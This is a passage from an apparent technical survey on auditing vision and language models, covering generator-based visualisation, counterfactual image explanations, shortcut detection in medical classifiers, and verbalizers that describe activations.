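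Delisle and Tan had a Qwen model and a Mistral model write labels and test each other's, so neither tested its own. To measure how much scores rise when the same model writes and tests the labels, researchers would also need each model to test its own labels on the same snippets, and people to do the same task for comparison.

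## What an image generator can and cannot draw

An auditor of a vision model can look at pictures of what a unit responds to instead of reading a label. The simplest are photographs that strongly activate the unit, but a photograph contains many things at once. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters.

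Researchers therefore also make images from scratch, a method called activation maximisation. They start with random pixels, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjust the pixels to increase the activation, and repeat. The result usually looks like noise, because natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images and many unnatural ones also activate the unit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the resulting patterns to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.

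### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the noise by searching only among images that a generator can produce. Let $G(z)$ be the image that the generator draws from a code $z$, and $a(x)$ the unit's activation on an image $x$. They looked for the code

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big[\,a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert\,\big]$$

At each step, the generator draws an image, the target computes the unit's activation, and the software works out how to change the code to raise that activation. Both networks stay fixed. The second term penalises large codes, and the researchers kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, with $\lambda = 0.005$. How recognisable an image was did not correlate with how strongly it activated the unit.

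The image for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that the unit responds to grass. But the generator had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the classifier. If mowers usually stand on grass in those photographs, the generator could have added the grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

To find out how much of the images came from the generator, the researchers trained three new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. In the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, swapped the colours, or blurred the photographs. The original generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs, still produced images of the altered classes with cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details.

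This is good evidence that a generator can pass on unusual properties of what a unit has learned. It doesn't settle the question about grass, because the researchers didn't test a generator that had learned to add something the unit ignores. The generator also drew faces badly, and its images got worse as the target's architecture became less like that of the network it had learned to invert. A poor image can therefore reflect a mismatch between generator and target.

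Diffusion models have since made the images more realistic. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text prompts. The method adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the image depends only on that noise and on the vectors that normally encode the prompt. It adjusts both to raise a unit's activation. The images suggested that one unit, which earlier researchers had linked to the class "fiddler crab", responds to sand.

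The same method can edit a photograph until a classifier's decision changes, or search for images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP classed as "waffle iron" and of a spoon on a wooden table that it classed as "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same mistakes on real images of these things that the researchers then retrieved from the web, so the evidence for the errors no longer depended on the generator.

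Other methods change how the search works. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt whose image activates the unit, so it can only find what a prompt can express. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a model whose codes they can edit directly, without running a new search for each image.

### Who put the grass there?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula for the balance between generator and target. Ideally, the probability of drawing an image $x$ would be

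$$q(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the generator would draw the image without guidance, $s(x)$ is the activation of the unit or feature, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the generator as the prior. When $\beta$ is zero, the images are realistic but do not depend on the unit or feature. As $\beta$ grows, the activation counts for more and realism counts for less, and the images may eventually become unreadable.

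Between these extremes, the generator's prior still determines everything that the unit ignores, as it does for any intermediary. Suppose the generator puts grass in 90 percent of its pictures of mowers. If the unit responds only to the mower, 90 percent of the guided pictures of mowers will also contain grass, however strong the guidance. If grass instead lowers the unit's activation slightly, so that $\beta s$ is 1 lower with grass than without it, the odds of grass fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and 77 percent of the pictures still contain it. An auditor who looked only at these pictures would probably conclude, wrongly, that grass raises the unit's activation. Comparing them with unguided pictures of mowers would reveal the drop from 90 percent.

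Zhou and colleagues generated images to activate a feature of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, while also rewarding the images for matching a fixed text prompt. As they increased the reward for matching the prompt, the subject of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The activation level therefore did not determine the subject, and any one of the images would have looked like a reasonable answer to what activates the feature.

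Zhou and colleagues also compared their diffusion method with two older ones on 100 features, at similar activation levels. Four people scored how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for a method that optimises an image directly and 1.95 for one that searches for a prompt. These scores measure how plausible the images are, not how faithful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the target.

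### Objects that generators leave out

A search through a generator's codes can only find what the generator can draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured what GANs leave out. They used another network to assign every pixel to one of 336 object classes, then compared how much area each class covered in 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on pictures of churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

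A single distance summarises the differences between real and generated images. It is zero when the areas that objects cover have the same averages in both sets and vary together in the same way. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

A generator might be able to draw an object that it rarely draws, so Bau and colleagues also tried to reproduce particular photographs. Finding the best code for a photograph is difficult in a deep generator, so they searched for the best input to its later layers instead. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and more, so if they can't reproduce an object, neither can the whole generator. In the closest reproductions, large human figures and some other objects were missing altogether. The GAN had filled the space with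 a plausible scene, so an auditor would see no sign that anything was missing.

Diffusion models also suppress some concepts and exaggerate others. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) had four diffusion models draw images from the captions of 10,000 real images, then compared how active 32,000 SAE features were on the real and generated images. All four models failed to draw plain white areas on documents, and all exaggerated the shadows under animals. Other suppressed concepts included bird feeders and DVD discs, and other exaggerated ones included wood textures and palm trees. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest errors.

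Some gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. Stable Diffusion 1.5's pattern of errors correlated at 0.82 with version 2.1's, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. An auditor who repeats a search with a second generator should therefore choose one from a different family, though this won't help with gaps that all the generators share. Bohacek and colleagues could measure only concepts that their SAE had learned. They also counted what the models drew from captions, and a guided search may reach some images that captions rarely produce.

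More recent models also leave out things they can draw separately. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, gave two models from 2024 prompts that named between two and six objects. The scores, out of 1, fell steeply:

| Objects in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
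| SD3.5-Medium | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

If FLUX left out each object independently 10 percent of the time, it would score 0.81 with two objects and 0.53 with six. Its actual six-object score of 0.18 suggests that each object is more likely to be left out when there are more of them. This matters for a unit that responds to a combination of things, because the generator may omit one of them. Baek and colleagues raised the six-object score to 0.40 by intervening on FLUX's internal vectors, so at least some of the omissions can be corrected.

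Generated images can also be too similar to each other. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that text-to-image models often produce images with too little variety, such as apples that vary too little in colour. If every picture for a unit shows a red apple, the redness may come from the generator rather than the unit.

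### Drawing many images from one representation

An auditor can examine what a whole activation vector encodes about an image, rather than what excites one unit. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained diffusion models to draw images from such vectors. A vector doesn't determine every detail of an image, so the diffusion model fills in the rest differently each time it starts from new noise. Bordes and colleagues therefore drew several images from the same vector. The details that vary between these images come from the generator, so only the features they share are evidence of what the vector encodes.

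Self-supervised vision models learn without labels. They often have a main network, the backbone, followed by a small one, the projector, which researchers usually remove after training. In one study, images generated from the backbone's vector kept an animal's pose and size, while those generated from the projector's vector varied much more, so the projector had apparently discarded this information. Linear probes classified photographs about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurately from the backbone's vector than from the projector's, which also suggests that the projector loses information.

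A detail that appears in every generated image is weaker evidence of what the vector encodes when the generator tends to add that detail anyway. If it puts grass under 90 percent of mowers, seven images generated from a vector that encodes only "mower" will all contain grass 48 percent of the time ($0.9^7$). A better test is to change the original photograph and check whether the generated images change in the same way. Bordes and colleagues did this with several properties. When they made a photograph black and white, the images generated from the backbone's vector also lost their colour, which the generator's tendencies can't explain.

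Variation between drawings can also mislead, because the generator may fail to use information in the vector. To check, Bordes and colleagues passed the drawings back through the target and ranked a large set of real photographs by how close their vectors were to each drawing's. The original photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the four self-supervised models, so their drawings matched the vectors well. The average rank was 5.65 for a model trained with labels, so variation in that model's drawings is weaker evidence that a detail is missing from its vectors.

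### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem in trying to reconstruct what people see from brain scans. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined methods in which a regression translates the scan into features, including CLIP's, and a diffusion model turns these features into a picture. The results on a large public dataset looked impressive. The researchers reproduced much of that success, then tested where it came from.

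Two such methods still produced realistic pictures on another dataset, whose test images had been chosen to differ from the training images, but the pictures matched the originals much less well. The methods produced realistic scenes even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator gave less realistic but more faithful pictures on both datasets.

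Next, they destroyed the information in the scans by shuffling the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) among the test images, so that no scan corresponded to any image. They then generated five pictures per image and kept the one most similar to the original, as one of the published studies had done. Some of the selected pictures were still convincing. Selection makes this much more likely. If a random picture has a 20 percent chance of looking right, the best of five looks right 67 percent of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$).

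The public dataset also made the task easier than it seemed. Its images formed only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes or tennis, and many of the same subjects appeared in both training and testing. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from the training data, the accuracy of identifying that cluster from the translated features was often 0 percent. With the full training data, they tested whether the features matched the correct image better than any of 8,859 training images. CLIP features almost never did. Features from the older method did moderately well, so the scans contained information that the newer method failed to recover.

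A common score had hidden these failures. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the correct image than to one other image from the test set. If a method can identify the category but nothing else, and the test has $k$ equally large categories, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\times 0.5 + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\times 1$$

With two categories this is 75 percent, and with 40 it is almost 99 percent, although the method can't tell two giraffe pictures apart.

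Finally, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true features of each image, as if the translation from the brain had been perfect. The pictures showed the right kind of thing but still differed visibly from the originals, so better scans alone could not have fixed the problem. They concluded that the realistic reconstructions were mostly a blend of classification into familiar categories and invention by the generator.

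*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to weigh the evidence that a reconstructed picture reflects brain activity. Suppose a picture looks realistic 95 percent of the time when it reflects the brain's activity and 90 percent of the time when it doesn't. Realism then favors a genuine reconstruction by only about 1.06 to 1. If a genuine reconstruction picks out the correct image from 100 similar candidates 90 percent of the time, and a spurious one does so 1 percent of the time, success favors a genuine reconstruction by 90 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but researchers can measure the second rate in each pair by running the whole procedure on data without a signal. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, recommends the same control. As the signal weakens, the output approaches the generator's typical picture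 for the category but looks just as realistic.

Auditors of AI systems have an easier task in some respects than researchers who decode brain scans, which are noisy and expensive. Auditors can record a target's activations exactly, for as many images as they like. They can also shuffle the activations among images, decode them, and check how many of the resulting pictures they would have accepted as explanations.

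## Counterfactual images of a classifier's decisions

To study why a classifier made a particular decision, an auditor can have a generator alter the photograph until the decision changes. The differences between the original and the altered picture suggest what the decision depended on, which a picture of what activates a unit does not show.

### Searching for the smallest change

Let $x$ be the original image, $C$ the classifier and $y'$ the decision the auditor wants to reach, such as "healthy" for an X-ray that the classifier labelled "sick". As before, $G(z)$ is the image that the generator draws from a code $z$. The search looks for the code

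$$z^* = \arg\min_z \big[\,L_{\text{class}}(C(G(z)),\,y') + \lambda\, d(G(z),\,x)\,\big]$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives $y'$ a high probability. The second is the distance between the new image and the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. A typical search has five steps:

1. The software finds a code whose image closely resembles $x$.
2. The generator draws the image and the classifier scores it.
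3. The software adjusts the code to reduce the loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the decision flips. If the decision doesn't flip, it gives the classification term more weight and tries again.
5. The auditor compares the original with the result.

As with activation maximisation, searching a generator's codes instead of pixels keeps the images realistic but limits which changes the search can find.

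StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), trains a GAN for one particular classifier. An encoder turns each training image $x$ into a code, and the generator redraws it as $x'$. Besides the usual GAN training, the loss includes the term

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The generator is trained with a penalty that is zero when the classifier gives the original image and its reconstruction the same probabilities, so the generator has to preserve details that affect the decision. After training, the software varies each of the generator's style coordinates, which are numbers that tend to control one visual property each, such as the size of a cat's pupils. It moves each coordinate up and down on many images and picks the one with the largest average effect on the classifier. It then sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a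 large effect and repeats the search on the rest. The auditor gets a list of separate attributes instead of one combined change.

Including the classifier in the GAN's training matters most when decisions depend on fine details. For a classifier that detects an eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing up to ten attributes flipped the decision on 100 percent of the test images when the GAN was trained with the classifier. The figure was 0 percent for a GAN trained without it, because all the images that GAN produced looked healthy. For a classifier of how old a face looks, the figures were 94 percent with the classifier and 93 percent without it.

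*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which uses a diffusion model instead. DiME adds some noise to the photograph and removes it in 60 steps, nudging the image towards the new decision at each step. The classifier was trained only on clean images, so at every step DiME removes all the remaining noise before applying the classifier. One edit therefore runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, estimate the clean image in a single step, which makes the process about 20 times faster.

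DiME, which edits photographs with a diffusion model, flipped 97.6 percent of a classifier's decisions about whether a face was smiling. In a smaller test, adding and removing noise without guidance flipped 8.6 percent of decisions. Some of the differences between a photograph and its DiME edit therefore come from the diffusion model redrawing the photograph. An auditor can estimate how many of the differences do by making unguided edits of the same photographs.

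### Blaming the wrong attribute

Suppose a classifier labels faces as young or old by their wrinkles alone. In the generator's training photographs, wrinkles and grey hair, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8. One face needs 1.5 more units of wrinkles before the classifier labels it old.

If both attributes depend linearly on the generator's code, and the numbers in the code are independent and normally distributed, the smallest change in the code that adds 1.5 units of wrinkles also changes the hair:

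$$\Delta_{\text{hair}} = \rho\,\Delta_{\text{wrinkles}} = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$$

This change has a length of 1.5. Adding the wrinkles without changing the hair would require a length of $1.5/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 2.5$, because wrinkled faces with dark hair are rare in the training photographs. A search for the smallest change in the code therefore alters both the wrinkles and the hair.

Hair fills more of the picture than wrinkles do, so the auditor may well conclude that the classifier relies on grey hair. The auditor could test this by greying only the hair in the original photograph, and would find that the classifier's output stays the same. Repeating the search with another generator would be a poor check if that generator had learned from the same photographs. A penalty on pixel changes discourages the unnecessary edit to the hair, but may not be strong enough to prevent it.

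Real face editors do make such linked changes. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) report that their editor changes other attributes along with the intended one. They consider this a strength because it keeps the faces realistic. But they also use the edits to calculate how necessary an attribute is, meaning how often a positive decision would turn negative if the attribute changed. If an edit for baldness also makes the face look older, the score for baldness includes the effect of age.

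Whether a linked change is a mistake depends on the auditor's question. An auditor should change only the hair to test whether the classifier uses hair colour, but should let the hair turn grey, as it normally does with age, when testing whether the classifier treats older people differently.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, make this choice explicit with a diagram of which attributes cause which. If the diagram has an arrow from age to grey hair, editing age also changes the hair, but editing the hair doesn't change age. They criticise earlier face audits for ignoring these causal links, including one by Denton and colleagues that moved along lines in a GAN's latent code. With their method, they found that a classifier of attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not with respect to wearing a necklace. Such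 results depend on the diagram, which the auditor has to assume.

### A shortcut the generator cannot draw

A counterfactual image can also miss the main thing a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays computes the score

$$s = 4m + d - 3$$

and reports disease when $s$ is above zero. Here $m$ is 1 if the image carries the mark of a particular hospital scanner and 0 if it doesn't, and $d$ measures how cloudy the lungs look, from 0 to 5. The classifier reports disease in every marked image, even when the lungs are perfectly clear (4 + 0 − 3 = 1).

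An auditor starts from an X-ray with no scanner mark and $d = 1$, which scores −2. Adding the mark would raise the score to 2 and flip the decision. But the generator can't draw the mark, just as some GANs leave out whole classes of object, so the search instead makes the lungs cloudier until $d$ passes 3. The auditor sees clear lungs turn cloudy and correctly concludes that the classifier responds to signs of disease in the lungs, but misses the stronger influence of the scanner mark because neither image contains it.

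The auditor would have a better chance with a marked X-ray. The generator's copy would lack the mark, so with $d = 1$ the score would fall from 2 to −2 before the search had changed anything. The auditor would miss this drop if they compared the edited image only with the generator's copy. Dash and colleagues make that comparison for a good reason, to keep copying errors from counting as effects of the edit, but an auditor should also check whether copying alone changes the decision. The extra term in StylEx's training penalises such changes.

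### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether counterfactual images reveal a shortcut by training a classifier on data that contains a known one. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) used two sets of chest X-rays in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. In the first, the shortcut was a black dot in the centre of most images showing pneumonia and only a few healthy ones. The second had a real shortcut, medical devices such as pacemakers, which were visible in most images of patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but in few images of healthy people.

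They trained two classifiers on each set. One was an ordinary classifier. The other was a debiased classifier, whose training took separate account of the rare groups, such as sick patients without a dot, so that relying on the shortcut would cost it more. A GAN then produced counterfactual images for each classifier. To measure whether the edits affected the shortcut, the researchers trained a detector $D$ to recognise it and calculated

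$$\text{SCLS} = |D(x) - D(x_{\text{cf}})|$$

where $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual image and SCLS stands for Spurious Correlation Latching Score.

| | Dot, ordinary | Dot, debiased | Devices, ordinary | Devices, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (out of 100) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Change in the detector's output (SCLS) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

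The first two rows, which are standard measures of counterfactual images, barely distinguish the classifiers. The third row shows that the edits mostly changed the shortcut for the ordinary classifiers and mostly left it unchanged for the debiased ones.

The GAN was trained to make "healthy" counterfactuals resemble real healthy X-rays, few of which had a dot, so it could have removed dots even if the classifier didn't rely on them. But it was trained toward the same goal with the debiased classifier and mostly left the dots in place, so most of the difference must come from the classifiers. The test was still easier than a real audit, because the GAN could draw both shortcuts and the researchers knew what to look for.

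Jeanneret and colleagues consider planted shortcuts too extreme. In the usual test on faces, every man smiles and no woman does, whereas real attributes are correlated to many different degrees. They propose a measure called Correlation Difference, which uses the correlations already in a dataset:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \big|\,c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa}\,\big|$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between attributes $q$ and $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes in $q$ and $a$ when method $M$ edits images to change $q$. Lower scores are better. On CelebA, a collection of 200,000 labelled face images, DiME scored 2.30 and an older method, DiVE, scored 2.36.

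DiME had looked clearly better than DiVE on an older measure, the number of attributes an edit changes. For smiles, DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and DiVE changed 4.63. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that this measure penalises methods that reveal shortcuts, because showing a shortcut means changing more attributes.

But Correlation Difference compares the edits with the dataset, not with the attributes the classifier uses. In the example of wrinkles and grey hair, an editor that reproduced the correlation of 0.8 would get the best possible score for that pair, even though the classifier ignores hair. The measure can therefore give good scores to edits that lead an auditor to blame the wrong attribute.

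Weng and colleagues test a suspected shortcut more directly. They edit it in the image, for instance by removing a pacemaker from an X-ray, and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. A mask confines the edit to a small region, so correlated attributes elsewhere are less likely to change with it. To validate the test, they use classifiers trained on three datasets, in which 100, 75 and 50 percent of the positive cases contain the shortcut. The edits should have the largest effect on the classifier trained on the most biased dataset. The auditor has to suspect the shortcut beforehand, so the method is better suited to confirming a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one.

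### Steering edits towards signs of disease

Some researchers deliberately keep shortcuts out of counterfactual images. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, used chest X-rays from a public collection called CheXpert and again planted a black dot, mostly in images showing pleural effusion. The classifier learned little besides the dot:

| X-rays | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effusion, with dot | 97% |
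| Effusion, without dot | 2.2% |
| Healthy, with dot | 8% |
| Healthy, without dot | 100% |

Ordinary guided diffusion exposed the problem. For a healthy patient, for example, it simply added a dot. On average, the edits changed the output of a dot detector by 0.74. DeCoDEx adds a third term to the loss, which penalises changes in the detector's output:

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}$$

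The last term keeps the image close to the original. Adding the detector term reduced the change in the detector's output to 0.06. The edits then altered the lungs in ways typical of effusion and flipped every decision, up from 90 percent.

The classifier missed nearly every effusion without a dot, so the state of the lungs could not have had much influence on its ordinary decisions. Fathi and colleagues present the steered images as more accurate explanations, but the images show only that some change to the lungs can also flip the decision. This is the same error as with the scanner mark, except that here the researchers blocked the shortcut on purpose. An auditor who saw only the steered images might approve a classifier that mainly detects dots.

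The auditor would not have detected the steering from the size of the edits either. The average distance from the original was 0.036 with steering and 0.038 without it, although blocking the easiest route to a flip might be expected to require a larger change.

The results were less stark when the shortcut was a real medical device. The classifier recognised 93 percent of effusions with a device and 75 percent without one. Ordinary edits changed the detector's output by 0.20 on average and flipped 97 percent of the classifier's decisions. Steered edits changed the output by 0.07 and flipped 89 percent.

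Steered images can still help repair a classifier. Fathi and colleagues added 200 of them to the training data for the dot experiment and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 8 to 53 percent on healthy patients with a dot, and from 2 to 12 percent on effusions without a dot. Adding unsteered images instead gave accuracies of 17 and 0 percent. An auditor therefore needs unsteered images to learn what the classifier relies on, and may then want steered ones to correct it.

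### Signs of disease that come from the generator

An edited scan can also gain or lose signs of disease because of how researchers trained the generator. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warn of this for models that convert one kind of medical image into another. Many of these models learn to make their outputs match a collection of target images as a whole. If sick patients are unusually common or rare in that collection, the model may add or remove signs of disease.

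Suppose 50 of 100 input scans show a disease, but only 10 percent of the target images do. To match that proportion, the model has to remove the signs of disease from at least 40 scans. The results could look realistic, so Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to base diagnoses on translated images.

A counterfactual generator has the same problem if it is trained to make edited images resemble real images from the new class. It may then add features typical of that class even if the classifier does not respond to them.

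### Audits with medical experts

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, 2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They changed the generator's training so that it did not reward adding features typical of melanoma that the classifier ignored. To do this, they had the discriminator compare edited images with real images of every kind.

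They also made two edited versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant, and compared these with each other instead of with the original. Any change the generator makes to every photograph appears in both versions and does not count as a difference. To make the changes visible to people, the researchers lowered the weight on staying close to the original from 100 to 3, so the edits were not the smallest possible.

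Two dermatologists examined 960 pairs of images, made from 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers. They did not know which version the classifier had judged malignant. The difference they noted most often was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. But the pairs also differed in hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and how pink that skin looked. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted the same change in pinkness in 42 percent of the pairs from one dataset.

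DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of pinkness without a generator, by tinting 20,260 photographs with standard colour conversion and running the classifiers on them. As the pairs had suggested, making images pinker moved the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant. This is strong evidence that the colour itself affected the predictions, rather than something else the generator had changed along with it. The researchers could not run this test for most of the other attributes, because they had no reliable way to edit them separately.

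The skin around the lesion was often darker in the malignant versions, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers may respond to skin tone, lighting or camera settings. The generator may change these together, so the image pairs could not be used to separate their effects. DeGrave and colleagues consider all of these possibilities worrying.

The attributes that appear most often in such an audit are not necessarily the most important to the classifier. Experts can easily overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier, and an attribute that few photographs contain will rarely appear among the differences.

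In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks involving photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists interpreted the attributes StylEx found. Some were known signs of disease, such as the spokes that one kind of cataract forms in the lens.

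Other attributes were unexpected. For a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye, one attribute was thicker eyeliner, which raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. It also went with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup to infer the patient's sex. Few auditors would have thought to train a probe for eyeliner. The attribute might still include some other change around the eye. An auditor could check this by adding only eyeliner to the original photographs with ordinary editing software.

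The panel's explanations are less reliable than the attributes they explain. One attribute was the exposure of chest X-rays. The paper's results section links overexposed images to a prediction of "abnormal", but its abstract and discussion link underexposed images to that prediction. The panel's explanation, that sicker patients often have portable X-rays, which vary more in exposure, would fit either result.

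In another case, the panel expected a higher collarbone to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black, because of differences in who receives bedside X-rays. It lowered the probability instead, and the panel suggested that the dataset had an unusual mix of patients. Lang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and acknowledge that the experts could not interpret some of the attributes.

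### What people learn from counterfactual images

Tests with ordinary users have mostly measured how easily people recognise the changes. In one test in *Explaining in Style*, people saw two animations of the same attribute changing and had to pick out a third animation of that attribute. They were right 92 to 98 percent of the time across four classifiers. This shows that the changes were consistent, but not that people learned what the classifier relied on.

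Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differed in the position of their legs. Colour and body shape were also correlated with the kind of animal, but background and posture were not. By changing one attribute at a time, they confirmed that leg position, colour and body shape influenced the classifier in a consistent direction and that background and posture did not.

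They recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. One group saw counterfactual images. Another saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in sample images. A third group saw no explanation, only 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. Everyone then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier:

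| Correct answers | Counterfactual images | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Shape | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | 85% | 81% | 32% |

The overall difference between counterfactual images and sorted pictures was not statistically significant. Counterfactual images made people better at recognising that leg position and colour mattered, but worse at recognising that the background didn't.

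The cause was a slight change of background colour in the counterfactual images. A separate network measured this change at 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing it, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Sixt and colleagues used a classifier that can run in reverse to produce the counterfactual images itself, so a separate generator can't explain this result.

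## Language models that answer questions about activations

An auditor who uses a counterfactual image has to describe the difference in words. When the target is a language model, the auditor can instead pass its activations to a verbalizer, a second language model, and ask about them in plain English. The same verbalizer can take every question, whereas a probe needs new training for each one. However, the verbalizer can often answer from its own knowledge or from the text that produced the activation.

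### Inserting an activation into an untrained model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used an ordinary language model as the verbalizer, with no extra training. Their method has four steps:

1. The target reads a prompt, and the software saves the activation of one token at one layer.
2. The verbalizer, often a second copy of the target, starts reading a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X".
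3. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the verbalizer's activation for "X" with the saved one.
4. The verbalizer continues from that layer and writes its answer.

The researchers followed how a model works out a name by saving its activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and having the verbalizer describe them. It described Great Britain at the earliest layers, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

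Other prompts are used to elicit a fact. If the saved activation comes from the word "France" and the prompt is "The capital of X is", the verbalizer will probably write "Paris". As in the earlier example of Alice's country, the answer may come from the target or from the verbalizer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after step 3 can add information that the activation did not contain. This also affects their comparison with linear probes, which Patchscopes clearly beat on six of 12 tasks about facts and common sense. A probe has to extract the capital from the activation, while the verbalizer has already learned the capitals of most countries.

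Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time and tried to measure what the verbalizer adds. Their verbalizer might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation contained only "Mount Everest". They score each word $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability, given the words already written:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid h,\, t_{<i}) - P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

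After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is close to zero. But some words that the verbalizer adds can still score high. Inserting the activation for "France" makes "Paris" far more likely, so "Paris" would get a high score even if the verbalizer had added it.

### Training a verbalizer on questions and answers

An ordinary language model is not trained to read activations taken from the middle of another computation. Barez and colleagues consider this mismatch inherent in methods like Patchscopes. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained the verbalizer for the task. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary request. They had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction, then trained a copy of the target to produce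 those answers from the questions and the target's activations on the request.

Activation oracles are verbalizers with much broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target's instructions, taken from LatentQA
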